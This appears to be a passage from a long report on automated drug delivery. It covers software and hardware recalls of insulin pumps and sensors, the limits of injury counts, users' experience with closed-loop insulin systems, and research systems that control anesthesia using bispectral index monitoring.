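A more sensitive blockage detector can also cause harm. Some of Tandem's Mobi pumps falsely detected blockages and stopped delivering insulin until the user acknowledged the alarm and restarted delivery. Someone who slept through the alarm would get no insulin. Tandem had reported 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths by October 28, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026). Tandem told customers to stop using the affected pumps and issued new instructions for all the others.

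Tandem has had similar trouble with the parts that produce alarms. A software error could make its Mobi pump wrongly detect a failure in the vibration motor and stop delivering insulin. MedTech Dive reports four serious injuries. On the larger t:slim X2 pump, a speaker problem could trigger an error that also stopped delivery. HCAM's *FDA Alert* cites 59 reported injuries.

After a suspected vibration fault, a pump would probably be safer if it kept giving basal insulin and sounded its other alarms than if it stopped. There is a case for stopping a pump that may be unable to warn its user, but stopping is unsafe for someone who depends on the pump for all their insulin, especially at night, when they are slowest to respond.

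### Typing errors, flat batteries and silent alarms

In 2023, Insulet found that its Omnipod 5 app for Android phones ignored a decimal point when it was the first character typed. Unless the user noticed the error before confirming the bolus, entering ".2" delivered 2 units instead of 0.2, and ".20" could deliver 20. FDA's *Insulet Corporation Recalls Omnipod 5 Android App due to a Software Error* warns that the dose could be up to 100 times the intended amount.

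The automatic part of the system could do little about such a mistake. After a 20-unit bolus, stopping a basal rate of 1 unit an hour for four hours would withhold only 4 units, leaving the person with almost 16 units too many. The main protection was the confirmation screen, which worked only if the user read it. There were two reported injuries, so most users probably typed a leading zero or noticed the wrong dose.

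Insulet released a fix in December 2023 and blocked the old version of the app two weeks later, but similar faults then appeared on iPhones. In May 2025, Insulet warned that the iPhone app didn't recognize a comma as a decimal separator, so 0.1 units could become 1 on a phone with foreign regional settings (FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025)). In September, it warned that typing a digit while holding down on an entry field to magnify it could enter the digit twice, according to FDA's record of that recall.

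Such errors are hard to eliminate by testing. FDA notes that a modern pump may contain more than 100,000 lines of code, and that current methods can comprehensively test only the simplest systems. It recommends static analysis, in which a program searches the code for patterns that suggest a mistake, such as writing data outside the memory set aside for it. Code can pass this check and still contain other errors, such as mishandling a comma.

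A fault in an accessory can also disable the pump. Version 2.7 of Tandem's iPhone app, released in February 2024, could crash and restart repeatedly. Each restart added Bluetooth traffic, which drained the pump's battery until the pump shut down and insulin delivery stopped. Tandem released a fix in March, but some users still had the problem in August, when Tandem released a second fix, according to FDA's *Tandem Diabetes Care, Inc. Recalls Version 2.7 of the Apple iOS t:connect*.

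Other faults silenced audible alerts without affecting insulin delivery. Defective foam or an assembly error could disconnect the speaker in Dexcom's handheld receivers, which show sensor readings to people who don't use a phone. MedTech Dive (2025) reports that the receivers still vibrated and displayed alerts, though that may not wake someone whose glucose is falling at night. FDA's *Continuous Glucose Monitor Receiver Recall* advised users to test the speaker whenever they charged the receiver, but cautioned that the speaker could pass the test and fail later.

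When a sensor's transmitter failed, Dexcom's G7 phone app ended the session and asked the user to start a new sensor, but didn't show the "sensor failed" alert. Dexcom counted 54,684 related complaints between October 2022 and May 2025. A controller that uses the same sensor would also lose its readings and fall back to a preset rate, possibly without the wearer knowing why.

Errors in the dosing software are rarer in these recalls, but Tandem had two in 2025. In February, it found that Control-IQ+ could misjudge the glucose trend across a gap in sensor data if the reading before or after the gap was above 255. The controller could then give too much or too little insulin. Tandem phoned customers and told them to turn off the automation, which left them with their programmed basal rates (FDA's *Class 1 Device Recall Tandem Mobi Insulin Pump with Interoperable Technology* (2025)). In August,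 Tandem began another recall because later versions of the software could give an unexpected automatic bolus when paired with a Dexcom G7 sensor.

The number of people exposed depended heavily on when the company found the fault. FDA's record of the February problem lists only 85 Mobi pumps, whereas the August recall covered 122,958 pumps, according to RegDataLab's *Z-0232-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025). MedTech Dive reports that Dexcom caught a bug in its G6 Android app before the broad launch, when only 333 people had downloaded it. Releasing an update to a small group first limits how many people a fault can hurt, though it can't prevent the fault.

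### Unauthorized commands

Older MiniMed pumps had a poorly secured wireless link, which made home-built loops possible and also served the pumps' remote controls. Medtronic opened an investigation into the remotes in June 2018 and concluded that the weakness could cause catastrophic harm. It then recalled the 15,787 remotes it had shipped in the previous four years, although it had been selling them since 1999. The FDA's warning letter *Medtronic, Inc* (2021) criticized the company for not notifying every customer. Medtronic later agreed to retrieve the remotes from all active users.

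In December 2019, a customer blamed an episode of low blood sugar on insulin they had not programmed, and Medtronic referred the complaint to its cybersecurity team. Investigators checked data the customer had uploaded but not the pump's own history, which was the record most likely to reveal an attack. They closed the case in June 2021 without finding a cause. After the FDA objected, Medtronic read the history, found entries similar to those in the complaint and ruled out a cyberattack.

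### What the injury counts can show

The table gives the figures for five class I recalls.

| Recall and start date | Devices | Reported harm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 600 series ring, November 2019 | 463,464 US pumps | 2,175 injuries and 1 death by February 2020 | Replacement of damaged pumps; from October 2021, of all pumps with the clear ring |
| Omnipod 5 Android app, November 2023 | 28,919 in the US | 2 injuries, no deaths | Mandatory software update |
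| Tandem iPhone app, March 2024 | 85,863 in the US | 224 injuries, no deaths | Two software updates |
| Dexcom receivers, May 2025 | More than 700,000 worldwide | At least 56 injuries, no deaths | Free replacement |
| Abbott Libre 3 sensors, November 2025 | About 3 million | 860 serious injuries, 7 deaths | Free replacement |

Dividing reported injuries by the number of devices does not give a rate of harm, partly because a reported injury may have another cause. The injury count for the MiniMed ring comes from ACP's *Insulin pumps recalled due to incorrect dosing* (2020). Medtronic wrote in its *Update to Recall of MiniMed™ 600 Series Insulin Pumps* (2021) that its safety review, which included a panel of independent experts, had not confirmed that the ring directly caused the injuries and deaths. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but people with diabetes often have high or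 low glucose even when their pumps work.

Counts can also be too low. FDA found that Medtronic had not reported a case in which a pump malfunctioned and the customer's glucose fell to 36. Complaint totals for the same part can differ widely. ACP gives 26,421 for the ring, while the warning letter cites more than 74,000 between June 2016 and the recall.

The number of devices is no more reliable as a measure of exposure. FDA's record of the Omnipod comma fault lists 122,823 downloads but only about 80,000 active users, so dividing by downloads would understate the risk per user by about a third. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the incidence of the speaker fault was 0.015%, which is close to its 112 complaints divided by the 700,000 receivers. That complaint rate may understate the failure rate, because users may not notice a dead speaker until it fails to sound an alert.

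FDA's adverse-event database collects reports from manufacturers, clinicians and patients. For factory-calibrated sensors of the type that can drive automated dosing, annual reports rose 49%, from 254,833 in 2021 to 379,881 in 2025, according to FDA's *TPLC*. This rise doesn't show that sensors became less safe, because the database doesn't record how many people were wearing them. The totals also don't show how many of the people in the reports were using automatic dosing.

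The database is better at showing what kinds of problem occur. Of about 1.6 million reports from 2021 into 2026, roughly 40% mention a wireless communication problem, and 89% record no symptoms. High glucose appears in 121,229 reports, low glucose in 26,644 and ketoacidosis in 2,552. "Low readings" appear about four times as often as "high readings". False lows may be more common, or users may notice them more because they set off alarms that prompt people to check. A study that follows a known group of users, as FDA required for Control-IQ, can estimate a rate because it also includes the people who had no problem.

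Counts can still give an early warning if someone acts on them. Medtronic began investigating the broken rings in June 2016, the same month it applied for approval of the 670G, but did not start the recall until November 2019. By then it had sent FDA more than 57,000 reports about the rings, so both the company and the agency had the warning.

FDA blamed the delay on Medtronic's risk formula, which rated serious harm as "improbable". In 2021 the company revised the formula to divide by all the pumps it had shipped, including those still with distributors, which again made harm look rarer than it was. Medtronic also based its threshold for acceptable risk on death rates, and FDA objected that severe low blood sugar and ketoacidosis should count too.

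### Finding the faulty part

To find the cause of a bad dose, an investigator needs the sensor's lot number and readings, the version of the controller's software and the pump's record of what it delivered. FDA's warning letter to Medtronic shows how easily a company can lose track of this information, even when it makes every part. Medtronic closed two complaints about failed sensors without trying to find their lot numbers. In 20 of 25 complaints about its data software, staff recorded an unknown software error without trying to find out which version the customer was using. In 772 of 887 complaints about its redesigned ring, the company cited the old investigation of the original ring instead of opening a new one.

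When several companies make the parts, the investigator has to obtain those records from each of them. FDA's rules on logs and complaint handling, described earlier, are meant to make this possible. The unexpected boluses occurred when Tandem's pumps used Dexcom's G7 sensor, but the recall record attributes them to a defect in Tandem's software, and Tandem carried out the recall. Responsibility would be harder to assign for a single overdose that no one can reproduce, especially if the wearer did no fingerstick at the time and has thrown the sensor away.

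## How do people live with a system that doses for them?

In routine care, about a third of people who started Medtronic's 670G gave up its automatic mode within a year, although 80% of participants in the main trial had chosen to keep the device. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed patients who began using the 670G between May 2017 and May 2018. Of the 79 who returned for at least one visit, aged 9 to 61, at least 22 had stopped using Auto Mode by three months and 26 (33%) by twelve. Another five never came back, and if they had all stopped too, the share would be 37%.

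Sixteen of the 26 who stopped blamed problems with the sensor. Three had trouble getting supplies and three feared low blood sugar, while the rest preferred injections or stopped because of sports.

*Real world hybrid closed‐loop discontinuation* (2020) reports a similar pattern in 92 children and young adults, 28 of whom (30%) had stopped within six months. Most of them lasted at least three months, so initial confusion was not the main problem. They complained most about calibrating the sensor, the number of alarms and the time it took to keep the system working. The Endocrine Society's *New hybrid closed loop insulin pump proves hard to use* (2019) reports that in a third group, nearly a fifth of first-time users stopped, mainly because of the technical demands.

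Young people with high HbA1c, who had the most to gain, were the most likely to stop. Each additional percentage point of HbA1c multiplied the odds of stopping by 2.7. If someone at the group's average of 8.8% had a 30% chance of stopping, someone at 9.8% would have about a 54% chance (confidence interval 33% to 73%).

The 670G's rules for leaving automatic mode may explain part of this. Boughton, Hartnell and colleagues note in *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* (2020) that skipping meal boluses could push the controller to its maximum delivery and force the pump out of automatic mode. A teenager who often forgot to bolus would therefore lose the automation more often than a careful user, and would have to do more work to get it back.

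Some people never turn the automation on. Nefs (2022), in *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes*, describes a study of 32 adults at a US safety-net hospital, which serves many low-income patients. Of these adults, 31% never started the automatic mode. Black and Hispanic patients were overrepresented in this group, even though their insurance and education were similar to those of the other patients.

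### Fewer alarms and fewer exits

Manufacturers dealt with several of these complaints. Most newer sensors don't need fingerstick calibration. Medtronic's 780G gives correction boluses automatically, so users have to act on high glucose less often. Its controller can also stay at its delivery limits for longer. According to Boughton and colleagues, the 670G could deliver at its maximum for four hours and at its minimum for two and a half, whereas the 780G allows seven hours at the maximum and three to six at the minimum. This reduces interruptions, but a leaking pump can go three hours longer before the system requires a response from the user.

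A randomized crossover trial compared the 670G and 780G systems in 113 adolescents and young adults. The 780G produced fewer alerts, according to *New closed-loop insulin systems*. Kadiyala, Hovorka and Boughton (2024) report in *Closed-loop systems* that time in range was 67% with the 780G and 63% with the 670G. In the real-world studies they summarize, people kept the 670G's automation running 63% to 90% of the time, compared with 90% to 99% for the 780G and several other systems.

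Fewer people also seem to abandon newer systems. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, only 4 of 80 children and adolescents went back to injections within six months. But their HbA1c averaged 7.4% at the start, far below that of the young people in the 670G study, so they may have been more likely to succeed with any system. The figure also leaves out anyone who kept the pump but turned off the automation.

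Alarms remain a problem because reducing them can remove a warning that someone needs. Boughton and colleagues worry about alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding because the device sounds so often. They advise keeping audible alarms for dangers such as low glucose and setting others to vibrate or stay silent at night. This is sensible, but a high-glucose alarm silenced overnight could be the first sign of a failed infusion set.

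### Fake food and other workarounds

According to Nefs, entering fake carbohydrates to get more insulin may be more common than clinicians realize, because many people hesitate to admit to these "phantom boluses".

Suppose each unit of insulin lowers a person's glucose by 30 mg/dL and covers 10 grams of carbohydrate. Their glucose is 240 against a target of 120, and they have 4 units active, exactly enough to bring them back to target. They get impatient and enter 20 grams of imaginary food, so the pump gives another 2 units. A controller that includes food in its predictions, as Loop does, now calculates:

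predicted glucose = 240 + 60 (from the food) − 180 (from 6 units of insulin) = 120

If nothing else changes, the true result is 240 − 180, or 60. The controller has counted the insulin on board correctly, but it treats 2 of those units as covering a meal. If the person had taken those 2 units as an ordinary correction, the controller would have predicted 60 and could have started withholding basal insulin immediately. With the fake entry, it won't react until the sensor readings fall below its prediction. A controller that learns from past meals or total daily insulin may also carry the error into later doses.

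Some users have a good reason for wanting more insulin. In *Variability of Glycemic Outcomes and Insulin Requirements Throughout the Menstrual Cycle*, a 46-year-old woman using AndroidAPS said that when changing her settings had not worked, she added fake carbohydrates, after which the loop "reacts a little more aggressively". A better design would let her ask for extra insulin without inventing a meal. CamDiab's apps have a "Boost" function for this, which makes the controller more aggressive for a limited time.

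Taking a manual correction on top of automatic dosing can also cause a low. Boughton and colleagues warn that some bolus calculators count only earlier boluses, not the extra insulin the controller has delivered. This makes late meal boluses dangerous too. If a 60-gram meal needs 6 units and the controller has already given 2 extra units in response to rising glucose, taking the full 6 will leave the person 60 mg/dL below target. Boughton and colleagues advise reducing a late bolus, or skipping it and accepting higher glucose for a while. University College London Hospitals (UCLH) tells its patients that if the calculator doesn't offer a correction, they already have enough insulin on board.

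Users can also give the controller false information by accident. If someone takes off the pump to shower and doesn't suspend delivery, the controller counts the insulin that drips out as insulin in the body. Other users change their behavior to suit the algorithm. Nefs reports that some limit exercise or carbohydrates to increase their time in range, so a glucose report can look good even when the user's life has become more restricted.

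### What questionnaires and interviews show

People tend to describe larger benefits in interviews than they report on standard questionnaires. According to Kadiyala and colleagues, meta-analyses of randomized trials lasting more than eight weeks found little or no improvement in diabetes distress (the emotional strain of managing the disease) and no difference in fear of hypoglycemia.

A larger meta-analysis, with 9,253 participants, did find improvements. *Automated insulin delivery in older adults with type 1 diabetes* gives the reductions as 0.16 standard deviations for distress and 0.34 for fear of hypoglycemia. Conventionally, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. *Challenges in and opportunities for individualising diabetes technology*, a joint European and American position statement by Bruttomesso, Petrie and colleagues (2026), also concludes that automated delivery reduces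 distress. The average benefit is probably real but modest.

*Lived experience of fully closed-loop insulin delivery in adolescents* used both methods in the trial of CamAPS HX, which doses without meal announcements. The table gives the average questionnaire scores (lower is better).

| Questionnaire | Eight weeks with CamAPS HX | Eight weeks with usual pump and sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of hypoglycemia | 56.2 | 59.7 |
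| Diabetes distress | 63.4 | 71.9 |

Both differences favored the closed loop, but either could have been due to chance. With only 24 adolescents, the trial would probably have missed an effect as small as those in the large meta-analysis.

The 12 adolescents who gave interviews were much more enthusiastic. All said that managing diabetes took less effort and that they worried less about their glucose. One 20-year-old told friends, "I'm not really diabetic at the moment." Two liked not having to take out a phone or pump to bolus in front of their peers. But some ate more unhealthy food because they no longer had to dose for it, and three found the system too slow to bring down high glucose. The interviewer had helped care for two of them, which may have discouraged criticism.

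Another questionnaire asked the adolescents how much they expected the system to improve their lives and, afterwards, how much it had. The average score fell from 81 to 70 out of 100. The experience was still good, but apparently not as good as they had hoped. Even so, 21 of 22 said they would recommend a closed loop to others.

The evidence on sleep is mixed. In *What training and support do people need to make optimal use* (Lawton, Kyle and colleagues, 2025), a Control-IQ user said their frequent night-time lows had stopped completely. Of the 22 adolescents who answered a question about sleep, 12 said they slept better and three disagreed. Kadiyala and colleagues found no consistent improvement in studies designed to measure sleep. A controller can prevent lows that would wake the user, but its alarms can also wake them.

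Parents of young children benefit in ways that glucose measurements don't capture. In interviews that Kadiyala and colleagues review, parents described letting children go to sleepovers and trusting teachers or other parents to oversee the diabetes, and some returned to work. Questionnaires partly support these accounts, as caregivers' distress was 0.48 standard deviations lower in observational studies. Those studies did not assign families to treatments at random, so families who were coping better may have been more likely to get a system.

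### Too little trust and too much

New users often spend several weeks checking the controller's decisions, sometimes with extra fingersticks. Nefs reports that even experienced users trust the controller least around meals and exercise, and that people who have managed their own diabetes for many years tend to be more skeptical. Their skepticism is partly justified, because current systems handle meals and exercise worst.

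Boughton and colleagues describe "technologically competent" people whose interference with the system could worsen their glucose control, and others whom staff expected to struggle but who did well because they left it alone. Nefs reports that people with poor glucose control found it fairly easy to hand over decisions, while people with lower HbA1c and higher standards found it especially hard. This seems to conflict with the finding that young people with high HbA1c were more likely to abandon the 670G, but someone may be willing to let a controller decide and still be unwilling to calibrate its sensor several times a day. A system with less upkeep might suit the people who gave up on the 670G.

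People who trust a closed-loop system sometimes still override it. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, 24 adults, adolescents and parents gave interviews before using a closed loop and again three months later. Once they trusted it, most wanted to work with it by giving it information it lacked about changes in routine or the intensity of exercise. Someone who overrides it only because glucose is 220 has no extra information to add, since the controller has the same reading and a better count of recent insulin.

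There is less evidence on excessive trust. One 15-year-old using CamAPS HX said most of the time he wouldn't think about his glucose, because he knew the system could handle it. Not having to think about glucose is the main benefit of the system, but it also makes a leaking pump or a bad sensor harder to notice. Interviews can't show how often users miss such failures. A better test would measure how long people take to respond to a fault with and without automation.

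### Can people still dose by hand?

After only eight weeks without meal boluses, the adolescents took a few days to a couple of weeks to readjust to their old pumps. Many had erratic glucose during that time because they forgot to bolus. They had lost the habit of bolusing, but this doesn't prove they had lost the ability to calculate a dose. Nearly half had an easier transition because they moved to a hybrid system after the trial. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, four of five adults who moved to a hybrid system after a similar trial preferred the system without meal announcements.

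Nefs also lists declining skill at carbohydrate counting and anxiety about having to manage alone again among the possible effects of relying on a controller. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, which make these risks plausible, but measuring any loss of skill would require testing the same people's dose calculations before and after a year or more of automation.

Bruttomesso and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of people with type 1 diabetes no longer feel the warning symptoms of low glucose. Automated systems reduce their lows, but it is unclear whether the symptoms return. If they don't, these people remain at risk of an unnoticed low whenever the sensor or its alarms fail.

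Training therefore has to cover both using the automation and managing without it. The 22 Control-IQ users whom Lawton and colleagues interviewed in Scotland had completed online modules, passed a quiz and attended a one-hour online group session run by a company representative. They could also see research nurses at regular visits, which routine clinics may not be able to match. They still wanted help interpreting their data, adjusting settings and unlearning old habits, and some needed encouragement to take a more passive role.

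Boughton and colleagues teach users when to take over from the system. If high glucose comes with ketones, the user should switch to manual mode and take larger corrections. If the infusion set may have failed, they should inject the correction with an insulin pen and replace the set, because a dose from the pump might not reach the body.

Many patients are not equipped to switch to injections if their pump fails. Jones, Usala and colleagues (2024), in *Standardizing insulin pump back‐up plans*, checked the records of 89 pump users for a written plan with doses, a prescription for longer-acting insulin and supplies for injecting it. Only 33% had all three, and 47% had no documented plan. Some of them may have known what to do, but they could not have done it without the insulin and something to inject it with. In response, the team produced a one-page plan with troubleshooting steps and each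 patient's own doses.

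## How much of anesthesia has been automated?

In research, closed-loop systems have taken over most routine adjustments to the main anesthetic drugs, but in everyday practice, automation mostly means a pump that calculates how to reach a drug level the anesthesiologist has chosen. A specialist has to watch the equipment throughout, because a patient under general anesthesia can't notice a failure and step in, as someone who wears an insulin pump can by injecting insulin.

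### Three effects to control

General anesthesia combines unconsciousness, pain control and muscle relaxation. When all the drugs go into a vein, anesthesiologists often use propofol for unconsciousness, the opioid remifentanil for pain and rocuronium for muscle relaxation. A closed loop needs a sensor for the effect it controls, and some of these effects are harder to measure than others.

Muscle relaxation is the easiest part of anesthesia to automate. A device sends four small electrical pulses to a nerve in the wrist and counts how many times the thumb twitches. *Closed-Loop Control Better than Open-Loop Control of Profofol TCI Guided by BIS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2015) describes a Chinese system, CONCERT-CL, that uses the return of the second twitch to control the infusion of rocuronium, a muscle relaxant.

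Unconsciousness is harder to measure, but monitors can estimate it from the brain's electrical activity. Pain control has no reliable quantitative measure, according to *Clinical Performance of a Bispectral Index Controlled Closed-Loop Administration System* (Schiavo, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2024). An unconscious patient can't report pain, and a racing heart could be a sign of either pain or blood loss.

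### The bispectral index and its errors

The most popular monitor of anesthetic depth measures brain activity through electrodes on the forehead and converts it to a score from 0 to 100 called the bispectral index (BIS). A fully awake person scores close to 100, and the usual range for surgery is 40 to 60. The FDA approved the monitor in 1996, according to *Research progress on the depth of anesthesia monitoring based on the electroencephalogram*.

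The score combines several features of the signal. One is the share of the past minute in which the signal was almost flat, a sign of very deep anesthesia. Another compares the strength of fast brain waves (30 to 47 cycles a second) with that of slower ones (11 to 20). The manufacturer has not published the full formula, so Lee, Ryu and colleagues (2019), in *Data Driven Investigation of Bispectral Index Algorithm*, reconstructed it from the records of 5,427 patients. Half of their estimates were within about 4 points of the monitor's score. For the deepest anesthesia, their formula is roughly:

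BIS = 42 − 0.42 × (percentage of the past minute with an almost flat signal)

If the brain signal is flat 60% of the time, BIS is about 17. At normal surgical depth, the formula is more complicated and includes electrical activity from the forehead muscles. Each extra decibel of muscle activity adds about one point to BIS, even if the brain signal stays the same. BIS can therefore rise when a muscle relaxant wears off, and a controller may give more propofol to a patient who is already deeply unconscious.

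The opposite error could leave a patient awake and unable to move. In one experiment, researchers gave muscle relaxants to ten fully awake volunteers but kept the drug out of one forearm so they could still signal. BIS fell as low as 44, and in some volunteers it stayed below 60 for several minutes. A controller aiming for 50 would have treated them as adequately anesthetized and might have reduced their propofol. *Response of the GE Entropy™ monitor to neuromuscular block in awake volunteers* reports that a rival monitor has the same weakness and can also give different results for the same recording. If one system controls both drugs, the muscle relaxant it gives can distort the reading it uses to set the propofol dose.

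Lee and colleagues list many other sources of error, including pacemakers, warming blankets that blow hot air, low body temperature and the anesthetic ketamine. BIS also lags behind the brain. *Use of Intra-Operative EEG Monitoring for Nociception Balance Quantification* describes a similar index, qCON, for which researchers had to allow a delay of 50 to 55 seconds. That is much shorter than the hour and a half an insulin controller needs to respond fully to an unannounced meal. Propofol also wears off within minutes, so a propofol controller can correct a wrong dose much sooner.

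### Following a model or following the patient

The automation that anesthesiologists use every day is target-controlled infusion (TCI), in which the anesthesiologist chooses a drug concentration and a pump calculates the infusion rate needed to reach and hold it. *Target-Controlled Infusion of Propofol* explains that the pump uses a mathematical model of how the drug spreads through the body and leaves it, adjusted for characteristics such as age, weight and sex. The pump has no sensor of the patient's response, much like an insulin pump that tracks insulin on board but has no glucose sensor.

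TCI is common in some countries. In the United Kingdom, the share of general anesthetics given entirely into a vein rose from 8% in 2013 to 27% in 2021, and about 70% of these use TCI, according to *The future of target-controlled infusion and new pharmacokinetic models*. Early TCI pumps accepted only prefilled propofol syringes that they could recognize. Later ones work with other drugs and strengths but are less able to detect a wrong syringe.

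The models describe average patients. Researchers often excluded children, older people or people with obesity when developing them, according to *General Purpose Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Models for Target-Controlled Infusion of Anaesthetic Drugs*. Separate models for these groups help, but the user may choose the wrong one. A TCI pump can't detect when a patient responds unusually, so the anesthesiologist has to change the target.

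A closed loop can correct some of these errors itself. In *Safety, constraints and anti-windup in closed-loop anesthesia*, van Heusden, West and colleagues describe a patient in a Canadian study who cleared propofol unusually slowly. The controller kept reducing the infusion until the concentration predicted by the model reached the lower safety limit of 1.5 micrograms per milliliter (µg/ml). The brain monitor still showed deep anesthesia, so the limit had to be lowered to 1 µg/ml for this patient. When surgery later stimulated the patient, the controller increased the dose again.

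### From a BIS reading to a propofol rate

A French controller that adjusts both propofol and remifentanil has been through several trials. Joosten, Rinehart and colleagues (2020), in *Anesthetic Management Using Multiple Closed-loop Systems and Delayed Neurocognitive Recovery*, and Besch, Vettoretti and colleagues (2018), in *Early post-operative cognitive dysfunction after closed-loop versus manual target controlled-infusion*, explain how it works:

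1. The monitor smooths BIS over 15 seconds. The reading counts as valid only if its signal-quality score is above 50.
2. The controller compares the reading with the target, usually 50.
3. If the difference is small, it assumes that the strength of the painful stimulus has changed and adjusts only remifentanil. If the difference is larger, it adjusts both drugs.
4. TCI software converts the new target concentrations into pump rates.

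Suppose BIS rises from 50 to 53 when the surgeon makes an incision. The controller might respond with remifentanil alone. If BIS reaches 65, it might also raise the propofol target from 2.0 to 2.4 µg/ml, and the pump would run faster until the model predicted that the concentration had reached the new target. The model can be wrong about this patient without doing much harm, because the next BIS readings will show whether the change was enough.

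In the trial by Joosten and colleagues, the controller could set propofol only between 0.5 and 3 µg/ml and remifentanil only between 3 and 8 ng/ml, but the anesthesiologist could override these limits. Among the 45 patients assigned to automation, anesthesiologists exceeded the upper propofol limit in 9 and the upper remifentanil limit in 13, in each case to keep BIS between 40 and 60. The upper limits were therefore too low for a substantial minority of patients, and the system depended on an anesthesiologist to override them.

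A lower limit on drug concentration matters more in anesthesia than it does for insulin, because a monitor that wrongly shows deep unconsciousness could lead the controller to withhold propofol from a patient who is waking up. The Canadian limit of 1.5 µg/ml offers only partial protection, since Van Heusden and colleagues note that patients have woken at about 1.6 µg/ml once the infusion stopped. The French limit is a third of the Canadian one.

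Van Heusden and colleagues expected controllers to reach these limits mainly in unusual patients. But in a later study of the Canadian system, the lower propofol limit came into effect in 81 of 127 operations (West, van Heusden and colleagues, 2018, *Design and Evaluation of a Closed-Loop Anesthesia System With Robust Control*). Either many patients needed less propofol than the limit allowed, or the monitor often overestimated how deeply unconscious they were. In both cases, a fixed rule set the minimum dose for at least part of most operations.

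Losing the signal is also routine. In an operation that van Heusden and colleagues call typical, the surgeon's electric cutting tool blocked the brain monitor's signal after 14 minutes, and the propofol syringe ran out after 27. CONCERT-CL can hold its target concentration when the BIS signal is disturbed, so it works like an ordinary TCI pump until the signal returns. Holding the target is reasonable for a minute or two, but the patient may need more propofol if surgery becomes more painful in the meantime.

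### How far the research systems go

The Indian closed-loop anesthesia delivery system, CLADS, controls only propofol. It collects a BIS value every five seconds and recalculates the dose every 30 seconds, according to Sir Ganga Ram Hospital's *Performance Analysis of Hermetic Closed-loop Anesthesia Delivery System*. Each time, it compares the average of the first three values in that period with the average of the last three. If the values are 48, 50, 49, 53, 55 and 57, the average rises from 49 to 55, and the controller increases the propofol rate. The original version ran on a Pentium 4 computer connected by cables to a monitor and a pump. A newer version combines these parts in one unit, and the hospital is comparing the two in a trial planned for 150 patients.

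*Robotic Anesthesia* reports that in an early CLADS trial of 44 people having open-heart surgery, the automated group needed less propofol to lose consciousness and had less hypotension. In a later trial of 242 patients at several hospitals, CLADS kept BIS within 10 points of the target for considerably longer than manual control did (*Artificial Intelligence in Perioperative Planning and Management of Liver Resection*).

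Systems that also control remifentanil must do so without a pain sensor. The French controller infers pain from small changes in BIS. The Canadian one lets the anesthesiologist choose a baseline and adds remifentanil when the brain monitor's reading rises quickly. Adding remifentanil control to the Canadian system increased the time near the target from 84.3% to 88.2%. An Italian system, ACTIVA, instead gives remifentanil in a fixed proportion to propofol, which the anesthesiologist can change. In its trial of 139 patients, BIS was between 40 and 60 for 79.4% of the time. ACTIVA put patients to sleep faster than the French and Canadian systems, but it had less time in range than either and more time too deep. Schiavo and colleagues write that it "compares favorably" with both.

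McSleepy, which Thomas Hemmerling's group at McGill University in Montreal introduced in 2008, controls all three effects. It doses propofol using BIS, remifentanil using a pain score based on heart rate and blood pressure, and rocuronium using a muscle monitor. The pain score is the weakest of the three inputs because many things besides pain affect heart rate and blood pressure.

| System | Propofol | Remifentanil or other pain drug | Muscle relaxant |
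|---|---|---|---|
| CLADS (India) | Automatic, from BIS | Anesthesiologist | Anesthesiologist |
| CONCERT-CL (China) | Automatic, from BIS | Anesthesiologist, using TCI | Automatic, from twitches |
| French controller | Automatic, from BIS | Automatic, from BIS | Anesthesiologist |
| ACTIVA (Italy) | Automatic, from BIS | Automatic, in proportion to propofol | Anesthesiologist |
| McSleepy (Canada) | Automatic, from BIS | Automatic, from heart rate and blood pressure | Automatic, from a muscle monitor |

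Joosten and colleagues ran the French controller alongside one that gave fluids and another that adjusted the ventilator to keep exhaled carbon dioxide in range. The three worked independently, and the anesthesiologist still adjusted the muscle relaxant by hand.

### How much steadier is automatic control?

In a 2026 meta-analysis of 17 trials with 1,898 patients, automation increased the time BIS spent within 10 points of its target by 17.6% (Eichhorn, 2026, *Summary of "Closed-loop systems for automated hypnotic drug delivery during general anaesthesia"*). That is about 20 minutes in a two-hour operation, according to Medical Dialogues' *Would You Trust a Computer to Deliver Your Anesthesia?* Time with BIS below 40, which indicates overly deep anesthesia, fell by 17.2%. Time above 60 did not differ, so nearly all the benefit came from avoiding anesthesia that was too deep.

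Anesthesiologists have reason to err toward deeper anesthesia, since a patient waking during surgery is an obvious disaster, while the possible harm from an hour at a BIS of 35 is hard to see. A controller that responds equally to anesthesia that is too deep or too light will correct that habit. But the automated groups did not use less propofol overall, so the improvement seems to come from better-timed doses. Doctors could remove the breathing tube 1.7 minutes sooner on average, a small benefit to patients.

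The gain was smaller in the CONCERT-CL trial, which Liu and colleagues ran at three Chinese hospitals. They randomly assigned 180 adults to automatic or manual control of propofol and analyzed 175. Both groups had the same equipment and BIS monitoring, and only experienced anesthesiologists took part. BIS was between 40 and 60 for 84.1% of the time with automatic control and 79.9% with manual control, a difference of about five minutes in a two-hour operation. Removing the breathing tube took about nine minutes in both groups.

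In another Chinese trial, of 156 women having breast surgery, time in range was almost the same in both groups (68.7% and 66.7%), and the automated group received about a fifth more propofol. Automation probably helps less when the person it replaces is skilled and already watching BIS closely. It could help more in operating rooms where the anesthesiologist has more distractions.

*Performance of closed-loop systems for intravenous drug administration*, an earlier meta-analysis by Spataru, Eiben and Pluddemann, covered several types of drug. According to the abstract reproduced by IVTeam, automation shortened recovery by 1.3 minutes after propofol and by 9 minutes after muscle relaxants. Sensors measure muscle relaxation more directly than the other effects, which may explain the larger gain. The evidence for most outcomes was of low or very low certainty.

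### Do steadier readings help patients?

The case for automation depends on the claim that too much deep anesthesia harms patients, for example by causing confusion or memory problems after surgery. The trial of three controllers tested this in 90 people aged 60 or over at a Brussels hospital. One week after surgery, the median score on a 30-point cognitive test had fallen by one point in the manual group and was unchanged in the automated group. The difference was statistically significant and persisted at three months.

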